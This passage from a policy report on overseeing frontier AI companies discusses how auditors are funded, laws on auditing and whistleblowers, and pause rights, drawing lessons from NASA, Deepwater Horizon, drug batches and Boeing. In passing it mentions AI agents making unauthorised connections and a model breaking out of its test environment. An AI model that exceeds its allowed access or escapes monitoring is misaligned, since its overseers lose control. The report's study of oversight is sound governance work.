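AI companies have no such rules, and their arrangements vary. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had paid some outside testers and that payment did not depend on what they found. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but Transluce then needs donors to pay its staff, and OpenAI can still approve those staff and decide what they see.

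Four arrangements are possible for the longer term.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the auditor | Who can remove the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company payment | The company | The company | The company | An auditor who finds too much may lose the client |
| Pooled fund | All participating companies, through an independent body | The independent body | The independent body | Companies can leave the scheme unless a law keeps them in it |
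| Licensed private regulators | The company | The company, from a list the government has approved | The company can switch, and the government can revoke the licence | Companies may choose the most lenient regulator |
| State supervisors | Taxpayers, or the industry through compulsory fees | The government | The government | Political pressure, and difficulty matching the industry's salaries |

The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their own auditors, with a new one in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people check some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely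 to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so the central fund may not explain the whole result. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging whether a model would deceive its developers, where an auditor who gives the wrong answer is harder to catch. Gujarat had many factories and auditors to match at random, whereas a handful of companies build frontier models and few organisations can assess them. The result still supports the supervisor's pooled fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, provided that the independent body also chooses the auditors and checks their work.

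In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed licensed private regulators for AI. The government would choose the results it wanted, and private firms would compete to find the best ways to achieve them. This could attract technical experts whom a government could not afford. But a company could also take its business elsewhere after a harsh finding, much as Enron could have. The government would have to inspect the regulators and be willing to withdraw licences. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation.

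Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors have more secure access than the evaluators, because a bank cannot remove them. But secure access does not guarantee that supervisors will act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had examiners inside Wells Fargo during the years of fake accounts. In 2017, an OCC review found that the examiners had known since 2010 of hundreds of whistleblower complaints about sales practices but had not followed them up properly.

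A company could borrow from Sarbanes-Oxley without waiting for a pooled fund or a law. Its independent directors could appoint the auditor for a fixed term of perhaps three years, agree the fee at the start, and publish their reasons if they ended the contract early. Managers would still control access day to day, but could no longer remove an auditor by letting a short pilot expire.

### What the law requires and who can stop work

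California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, does not require an outside audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. An earlier draft required annual independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

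The EU comes closer to requiring outside checks. Companies that sign its code of practice agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators do not audit the company itself. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, whether or not the company signed the code.

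In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for an American law on frontier AI, including auditing and embedded evaluators. A legal duty to give evaluators access would answer Gyges' point about revocable authority, because Anthropic could no longer end that access at will.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced an arrangement that gives an outside auditor the power to stop work. Amodei's evaluators would verify, report and assess. Transluce can complain to the board committee, but its published terms include no right to halt work. The auditors whom Brundage and colleagues describe would give their conclusions to the company, its board and sometimes a regulator. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

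Financial auditors cannot stop a company from trading either, but a listed company needs audited accounts, so an auditor's refusal to sign can cause serious trouble with investors and regulators. At an AI company, very little depends on the outside auditor's opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose to change this by encouraging insurers to cover AI risks and making audits a condition of government contracts. Those incentives would work over months or years, too slowly to affect a decision about a rollout that is days away.

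A company could give outside auditors more influence at its own approval gates. OpenAI, for example, could require an embedded assessor's written opinion before its senior leaders let a frontier reinforcement learning run continue. The leaders would still make the final decision, but OpenAI could treat any decision to proceed against the assessor's opinion as an override, with a signed record for the board committee. Under the present terms, an embedded assessor who found the missing logs on Wednesday could tell OpenAI's staff and perhaps its directors, but the rollout would go ahead on Friday unless one of them stopped it.

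## Employees who report problems themselves

The engineers who run the monitoring system would probably notice nine days of missing logs before an embedded assessor did. An AI company has far more staff than auditors, and the staff work with its models every day. OpenAI's engineers, for instance, noticed their agents' unauthorised connections well before an audit explained them.

Employees are also harder to silence than a single office. A chief executive who wants to hide a problem might win over the head of audit or persuade the board to appoint a new one. But if ten engineers know about the problem and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With twenty engineers, it is about 88%.

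In practice the ten engineers would not decide independently. A company cannot win over all its staff, but if it dismisses one person who complained, everyone else may become more cautious at the same time. If each engineer's chance of reporting falls to 2%, the chance that at least one of them reports a problem drops to 18%.

Contracts can also keep employees quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and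 that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, though many of the risks they feared involved no lawbreaking.

### Employees and auditors compared

| | Employee who reports a problem | Internal auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whatever staff happen to see and recognise as wrong | Whatever is in the audit plan, including controls nobody has complained about |
| Timing | The same day, months later or never | Weeks for an ordinary audit, much less for automated checks |
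| Evidence | Often partial, and copying files to prove a point may breach a contract | Records and interviews from across the company |
| Confidentiality | The details may reveal who made the report, and a public report may expose secrets | Evidence stays under the company's security rules, but managers know who wrote the finding |
| Duty to act | Usually none | Professional standards require the head of audit to raise unacceptable risks |
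| Power to stop work | None | None, unless the company grants a pause right |

The difference in evidence can matter a great deal. In the earlier case, an engineer who went to a journalist on Wednesday would have been right about the missing logs, but could not have known that network records kept elsewhere showed no sign of an escape. An auditor with a right of access could have looked up those records, but might not have thought to check those machines until someone mentioned them.

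Whoever receives an employee's report may have no duty to act on it, or may have one and neglect it, as bank examiners did with hundreds of complaints at Wells Fargo.

Employees may also see less as AI takes over more of the work. If one AI agent runs an experiment and another reviews it, there may be no employee who knows enough to report a problem. Automated checks would still cover that experiment, so the case for relying on employees is likely to weaken over time.

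### Evidence from fraud

The best figures on how often employees uncover wrongdoing come from studies of fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly studies cases that its members have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of these frauds, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), the same share as in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024).

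Internal audit uncovered the most frauds after tips. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips were almost three times as likely as internal audit to uncover a fraud, which puts internal audit at about 15%. External auditors seem to find very little. In a much older edition of the study, summarised by The American Genius, they caught 3% of frauds, while 7% came to light by accident.

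Many tips come from outside the company, though. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* gives the 2026 shares of tips as 55% from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from vendors. Employees' tips therefore uncovered about 24% of the frauds, well above internal audit's share but much less than three times it.

The study includes only detected frauds, so it cannot show how many each method missed. It also doesn't measure how many frauds the prospect of an audit deterred.

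AI risk differs from fraud in ways that mostly weaken the case for tips. A bookkeeper who sees a colleague paying invoices from a fake company knows something is wrong, but a researcher who sees a strange test result may not, and experts could reasonably disagree about it. Customers and vendors, who supply about a third of fraud tips, cannot see an unreleased model. A typical fraud also lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and in that time an AI company might release three major models. The fraud figures are still a good reason to give staff a safe way to report problems, but they are a poor guide to how many dangerous models staff would catch.

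### What the law protects

Five sets of rules matter most for staff at frontier AI companies.

| Law | Whom it protects | Which dangers it covers when nobody has broken a law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents. Other employees can report only violations | Risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | In force since January 2026 |
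| Illinois' SB 315 | Much the same as in California | The same threshold | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors in any industry | Substantial dangers to public health or safety | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, including contractors | None directly, but the AI Act requires companies to manage systemic risks | In force |
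| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security | A bill |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this could mean almost everyone who works on information security or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors and outside evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

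The danger must also come from one of three sources: a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, one that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or one that evades control. A cyberattack directed by a person does not count, however much damage it does. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents.

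Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must give covered employees an anonymous way to report these dangers, or violations of the act, inside the company. The person who made the report gets monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, officers and directors see the reports and responses, except for anyone the report accuses. These are good rules, but a director who sees reports only once a quarter could learn of a warning only after the release it concerned.

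An employee who sues for retaliation under SB 53 must show that the report contributed to the penalty. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under the law if the company punished them.

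Illinois's SB 315 copies California's anonymous reporting channel, including the monthly and quarterly updates, and also lets covered employees use the state's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith. METR (2026) notes that this amendment does not specify who must receive the report, so it may protect people who go to the press. But only the attorney general can enforce SB 315 itself, whereas covered employees in California can sue, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

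New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions. Employees of AI companies in New York may still be better protected than those in California in one respect, because New York's general whistleblower law covers reports of a serious danger to even one person.

**European Union.** The Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. Workers can contact the European AI Office directly through an online tool. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against staff who report systemic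 risks to the authorities, and to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. METR describes the directive's protections as enforceable for employees whose contracts fall under EU law, which leaves out most staff at American companies.

### Dangers that break no law

Suppose an engineer in California wants to report the missing logs. If the company promised in its published safety framework to monitor its models everywhere, the gap breaches the framework. SB 53 prohibits large developers from breaching their frameworks, so any employee of one could report the gap and be protected from retaliation. If the framework does not mention monitoring, the engineer would be protected only as a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the gap created a specific danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Nine days of missing logs would be weak grounds for that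 belief.

A company can limit what its staff can safely report by writing a vaguer framework with fewer promises to break. The EU's AI Act leaves less room for this because it requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever they have promised.

Federal law has a similar gap. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment, as one did before reaching Hugging Face, and warned a government body. It is unclear whether any current law would have protected that employee. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, but only by government employees. Protections for private-sector staff mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

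The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the text before passing it. The draft Great American AI Act, a much broader bill, also contains whistleblower protections.

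Congress could end state protections by passing an AI law that overrides them, because SB 53 gives way to federal law. This now looks less likely. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress in December 2026 would override stronger state laws.

### Proposed changes to the federal bill

In July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA) proposed a set of amendments. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains them.

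| Subject | The bill now | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Requires a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger | Remove this condition |
| Violations | Federal law only | Add state laws on AI |
| People | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Add anyone with access to a system under a written agreement |
| Helping and refusing | Protects people who assist an investigation | Also protect people who help a colleague report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is unlawful |
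| Compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Say explicitly that this includes shares |
| Proof | The report must have contributed to the penalty | Presume retaliation if the penalty follows within 90 days, unless the company disproves it |
| Immigration | Does not mention visas | Ban threats to a worker's visa status |
| Contracts | A company cannot enforce a confidentiality agreement after a protected report | Ban agreements that discourage reports in the first place |
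| Court orders | Relief after the employee wins | Earlier relief, once there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation |
| Penalties | Only what the company pays the employee | Fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for a company, and prison for individuals who retaliate deliberately |
| Going public | Protects reports inside the company and to officials | Protect public disclosure if other channels fail or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious |

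The bill's most damaging weakness is the condition about an appropriate response. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost any action, such as opening a review. The condition has a reasonable purpose, because a company should usually have a chance to fix a problem first. A fixed deadline, with an exception for urgent dangers, would give the company that chance without making the employee judge its response.

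Extending the bill to people with access under a written agreement would matter most to outside auditors. An evaluator might discover that a company had published only its favourable test results. But the evaluator works for another organisation, which may not have a paid contract with the company, so the bill would not treat them as the company's employee or contractor. The staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce could be in this position.

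The proposed fines would be far larger than California's fines for retaliation, which are capped at $10,000 per violation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million.

The case for protecting public disclosure is less clear-cut. A warning in the press can reach people the company cannot influence, but details of how a model escaped or how to bypass its safeguards could help attackers. The proposal limits this risk by making public disclosure a last resort, except in an emergency.

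Legal protection for employees who report problems does not settle who will act on their reports. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. In an AIWI survey, every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. The unanimous result is striking, although people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

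### What companies have published

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerned that officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns.

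These documents describe how staff can report a problem but give outsiders little idea of what happens next. To judge a channel, an outsider would need to know how many reports it received, how quickly someone investigated them and how often a decision changed as a result. SB 53 requires large companies to give their directors the reports and responses, but does not require them to publish even the totals. From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary will not include reports that stayed inside a company, which are probably the majority.

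A company could publish those totals without naming anyone. A year with no reports could mean that staff do not trust the channel. In the ACFE's 2026 study, web forms were the most common way to submit a tip, ahead of email and telephone hotlines. But an engineer may reasonably doubt that a form filled out on a company laptop is anonymous.

### From a report to an audit, and back

An employee's report is most useful when it reaches someone who can check it. If the engineer reported the missing logs directly to the head of audit, the auditor could preserve the remaining records that day, confirm the gap and pause Friday's rollout. The records would then be the evidence for the finding, and nobody would need to know who had reported the problem.

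The team might still guess who reported the problem, particularly if only three people could see the logs. If auditors choose some audits at random, as Bodkin and colleagues propose, the head of research cannot tell whether a tip prompted a particular audit. The auditor could also check several teams' logs at once.

An employee who reports a problem is probably safer telling an internal auditor than an outside one. SB 53 protects reports to certain authorities, to the employee's superiors, and to another covered employee who can investigate the problem. A head of internal audit would normally fall into the last group, but an embedded assessor from METR would not, because the assessor is not an employee. Congress or a state could fix this by adding outside auditors to the list of people who may receive a protected report.

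An auditor can also become a whistleblower. Suppose the auditor reports the missing logs, the chief executive overrides the pause and the board does nothing. The auditor has a dated finding and perhaps a signed override, which is much stronger evidence than most whistleblowers have. If the company then states publicly that it monitors its models as its framework requires, it may be making a false statement about its compliance, which SB 53 prohibits. The auditor could report that to the attorney general without showing that the missing logs might cause a catastrophe.

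Illinois will soon add another way for an ignored finding to reach people outside the company. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large companies to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The company must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, which could include internal audit findings and override records, and must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Executives who sign an override would then know that an outsider might read it.

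## Whether pause rights are used under commercial pressure

An auditor with a pause right might not need it for years, then need it when a pause would cost the company the most. No frontier AI company is known to have given an internal auditor this right, so there is no direct evidence of whether auditors would use it under that pressure. Other industries have given people similar powers for decades, with mixed results. Quality staff in drug factories routinely reject batches, but airline pilots continue about 97% of the landings that they should abandon under their own rules.

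In some industries work waits until someone approves it, and in others it continues unless someone steps in.

| Setting | Power to stop | Who holds it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug manufacturing | Reject any batch, ingredient or procedure | The company's quality unit | The company cannot sell the batch |
| Airline landings | Abandon the landing and try again | The pilots | The aircraft lands |
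| Offshore drilling | Stop any unsafe task | Everyone on the rig | Drilling continues |
| Space shuttle | Block a launch until someone solves a known problem | NASA managers, who can also waive the block | The shuttle stays on the ground |
| Nuclear power | Order a reactor to shut down | The regulator | The reactor keeps running |
| Banking | Restrict a bank's business or withdraw its licence | The regulator | The bank keeps trading |
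| Aircraft design | Refuse to certify a design, or ground aircraft already in service | The regulator, which delegates many checks to the manufacturer | A new design cannot carry passengers, but a certified one keeps flying |

### Drug batches

The eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires every company that makes drugs for the American market to have a quality unit with the "authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects any procedure that affects quality, as well as drugs that another company makes under contract. It must review the production records before a batch leaves the factory. The company therefore breaks the law if it ships a batch without the unit's approval, even if a sales director wants it on the market.

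Quality units do use this power. ISPE's *Quality Metrics Pilot Program Wave 2* (2016), an industry study of 83 sites over two rounds, found that the typical site accepted about 99% of the batches it decided on. At that rate, a factory that makes 500 batches a year would reject about five. The companies volunteered for the study, so the worst factories are probably missing.

Rejections also seem to reflect real problems. Among 38 sites that made finished drugs, about 16% of production faults were repeats at the sites with the lowest acceptance rates, compared with about 8% at the sites with the highest. However, the figures don't show how many rejections managers opposed. The power to reject batches may work mainly because it is hard to dispute that a batch has failed a laboratory test against a written limit.

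In the 2025 fiscal year, the most common citation in US drug inspections was for quality units whose procedures were unwritten or not followed. It accounted for 243 of 2,837 citations, according to GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*. The same rule was also the most cited the year before, with 184 citations (Eglovitch, 2026). Neither figure is a count of bad batches that a unit should have rejected.

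Warning letters, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends about more serious violations, are better evidence of weak quality units. Bioprocess Online (2025) counted 54 citations in that year's letters for quality units with inadequate authority or poorly defined responsibilities. But inspectors record only faults, and FDA's *Inspection Observations* cautions that its published citation data are incomplete. The counts show that some quality units are weak despite their legal power to reject batches, but not how many.

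### Pilots, repair crews and safety representatives

Airlines set a height by which a landing aircraft must be stable, with its speed and rate of descent within limits. If it isn't, the pilots should go around (climb away and try again), and they need nobody's permission to do so. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) found that crews went around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Since 3.5–4% of approaches are unstable, pilots should go around 35 to 40 times in every thousand approaches, but they do so for this reason only about once.

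To find out why, the researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots about the last time they had landed from an unstable approach or gone around. If a pilot had done both, the researchers chose at random which one to ask about, so that pilots could not pick the more flattering memory. Pilots thought the airlines' criteria were unrealistic, and they underestimated the danger of continuing. A separate survey of 128 managers found that most were paying little attention to the problem. Only 164 of the 880 people who opened the managers' survey finished it. The low completion rate makes the results less reliable, but it also supports the finding that managers were paying little attention.

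The pilots had a point, because most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, while about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous result, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Curtis blamed "our ineffective go-around policies" in remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation. He and Blajev wanted airlines to adopt criteria that pilots would take seriously, set targets for following them, and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They thought automatic cockpit warnings might help most.

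An AI company should count both its pauses and the times when the conditions for a pause applied but nobody paused. If it counted only pauses, one pause in a year could mean that the conditions applied once, or that they applied 30 times and staff had learned to ignore them.

Repair crews at a water company stopped work far more readily. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, describe three months of research there, during which one of them went out with six crews. People who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. They did so because another crew had better tools or more people, because the shift was ending, or because the repair would cut off customers' water at dinner time. They did not have to persuade anyone, because a dispatcher arranged for another crew to do the job.

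Written safety procedures had much less effect. Crews filled in checklists before hazardous work, but the researcher saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once, when a pipe turned out to be inside a railway corridor and the crew needed a rail observer. Nearly every crew thought some items were impossible for anyone to meet, so giving the job to a different crew would not have made it safer. When a repair was urgent and nobody else was free, crews carried on.

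Because Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew did not finish as planned, many of these stops had little to do with danger. The results still suggest that people stop work more easily when it will get done anyway. An AI company could apply this by keeping a queue of approved jobs, so that pausing one training run would free its chips for another team instead of leaving them idle.

Workers in the liquefied gas industry seem to have been in a harder position. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports from ten focus groups that stopping unsafe work depended on the circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness. Experts who spoke to Safety+Health magazine said workers may be deterred by fear of punishment, pressure from colleagues, and the knowledge that another department would have to work faster to make up for lost production.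 They added that people disagree about what is dangerous.

Sweden settles such disagreements by bringing in a regulator. An employee who serves as a safety representative can suspend work that poses a serious and immediate threat to life or health, according to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*. The work stays suspended until the regulator takes a position, according to the authority's *Safety representatives*. The representative does not have to compensate the employer if the suspension was a mistake. *Skyddsombud i allas intresse*, a Swedish legal study, examined 200 of these suspensions. Representatives do use the power, but nobody knows how many dangerous jobs they let continue.

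### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and began one of the largest oil spills in history. Everyone on board had the right to stop unsafe work. The project was more than a month behind schedule and was costing BP, which owned most of the well, about $1 million a day.

That evening the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They released the pressure in the drill pipe several times, but it kept building up again, which they should have recognized as a sign that the well was leaking. They decided that the reading had a harmless cause, repeated the test through a different pipe, got the result they expected and carried on. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that neither the industry nor the government had a standard procedure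 for running or interpreting the test.

The right to stop work did not help because the people in charge of the test had convinced themselves that the well was safe. Pressure to finish may have made them more willing to accept the harmless explanation, though this is hard to prove. Giving everyone the right also meant that no particular person had to say whether the test had passed. US regulators later made stop-work authority compulsory offshore and required companies to identify one person on each rig with final authority over safety decisions.

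An internal auditor who had to approve the test might have asked why the two pipes gave different readings. But one who relied on the crew's explanation could easily have made the same mistake.

### NASA's waivers

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. NASA had known about problems with the seals for years. In July 1985, after hot gas had damaged them on an earlier flight, it imposed a launch constraint, a formal block on flights until someone solved the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster, found that the senior managers who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

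The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting until the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. They could show that cold made the seals less reliable, but not that the seals would fail below that temperature. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's executives reversed it. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the discussion.

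NASA was capable of delaying this launch. It had called off an attempt the previous morning because the crosswind at the emergency runway was above the limit. Everyone had accepted the wind limit in advance, but the engineers had to argue for a temperature limit the night before the launch.

In 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue their requests, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had expected engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

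The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA already applied a similar principle to software on which astronauts' lives depend. A separate team checks that software, under separate managers and with its own budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe this as a test of technical, managerial and financial independence. Mulloy's waivers would have failed the test, since he was responsible for delivering the boosters whose flaws he was excusing.

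NASA's stronger safety roles soon came under pressure. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained publicly that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials put their objections in writing but did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew would have a refuge. Discovery flew safely that July.

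A safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right, since Challenger's boosters had also survived earlier flights with damaged seals. But unlike the managers who approved Challenger's launch, Griffin knew what he was overruling. NASA's experience supports written overrides as well as an independent power to block work, as long as the record reaches the person making the final decision.

### A reactor that stayed open

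The federal regulation 10 CFR 50, Appendix B, requires quality assurance staff at American nuclear plants to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". They must report to managers senior enough to protect that independence, and must have the authority to identify problems and check that they are fixed. The regulation does not authorize them to shut down a reactor, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a shutdown.

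In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the operators of plants at highest risk to inspect their reactors for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but did not issue it, and the two sides agreed that the plant would shut down by 16 February. During the inspection, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure.

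The plant's quality assurance staff had missed the danger too. After an earlier refuelling, they had praised engineers for thoroughly cleaning acid deposits off the lid, although some remained. The law required the staff to be independent of cost and schedule concerns, but that was of little use if they accepted the engineers' account of the work.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency's chairman disputed this. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant. Without it, staff had to weigh a definite cost to the company against a risk that they could not measure precisely. An AI auditor would be in much the same position if the pause right covered any work that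 seemed too dangerous.

### Supervisors who held back

Between 2018 and 2022, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them posing a high or critical risk. It also repeatedly opened enforcement proceedings. In March 2023, customers withdrew their money so quickly that the Swiss government arranged a sale to a rival, UBS, over a weekend.

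Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that FINMA used many of its powers but never the strongest. It had good reason to be cautious, because closing a bank of that size could have set off the crisis it was trying to prevent. But a company can easily ignore a power that destructive. FINMA later asked for stronger intermediate powers, including the power to fine banks, which it lacked. This suggests that, at an AI company, a right to pause one rollout would be more useful than a right to shut down all training, which an auditor might never dare to use.

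The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator leaves safety checks to the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve many parts of the design on its behalf and left much of the assessment of MCAS to the company. MCAS was software that could push the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A congressional investigation cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the respondents who did such checks said they had experienced undue pressure.

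Delegation was only part of the problem, because the FAA kept the power to ground the aircraft. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and grounded them three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. The FAA seems to have found it easier to assume that a fix would arrive in time than to ground a popular aircraft based on an estimate.

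In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing, asked the head of the 737 factory to shut down production because exhausted staff were making too many mistakes. Pierson could only recommend a shutdown to an executive whose job was to deliver aircraft, and production continued. Investigators did not trace either 737 MAX crash to errors in the factory, so a shutdown might not have saved anyone.

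### Pauses that leave no trace

Disasters are a biased sample of how people use the power to stop work, because investigators write long reports about failures to stop and almost nothing about the times people did. Suppose people with this power faced 100 serious dangers and stopped work in 95 cases. If one of the other five ended in an accident, the public would hear about that failure and none of the 95 successes.

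A successful pause is also hard to tell from a needless one. If NASA had waited for warmer weather in January 1986, Challenger might have flown safely a few days later, and Thiokol's engineers might have gained a reputation for being too cautious about cold weather. For the same reason, nobody has a good estimate of how much money unnecessary pauses waste.

The best-known successful pauses tend to follow an accident. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection and stopped Boeing from increasing production of the model. It kept the limit at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025, at considerable cost to Boeing. The FAA plainly could act against the company's commercial interests, but doing so was much easier after an accident than it would have been on the basis of a statistical forecast.

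Counts of routine decisions avoid most of this bias. Drug factories record both accepted and rejected batches, and airlines record unstable approaches even when the landing is uneventful. The two sets of counts support opposite conclusions about whether people use their power, so selection cannot fully explain the failures.

### What makes people stop

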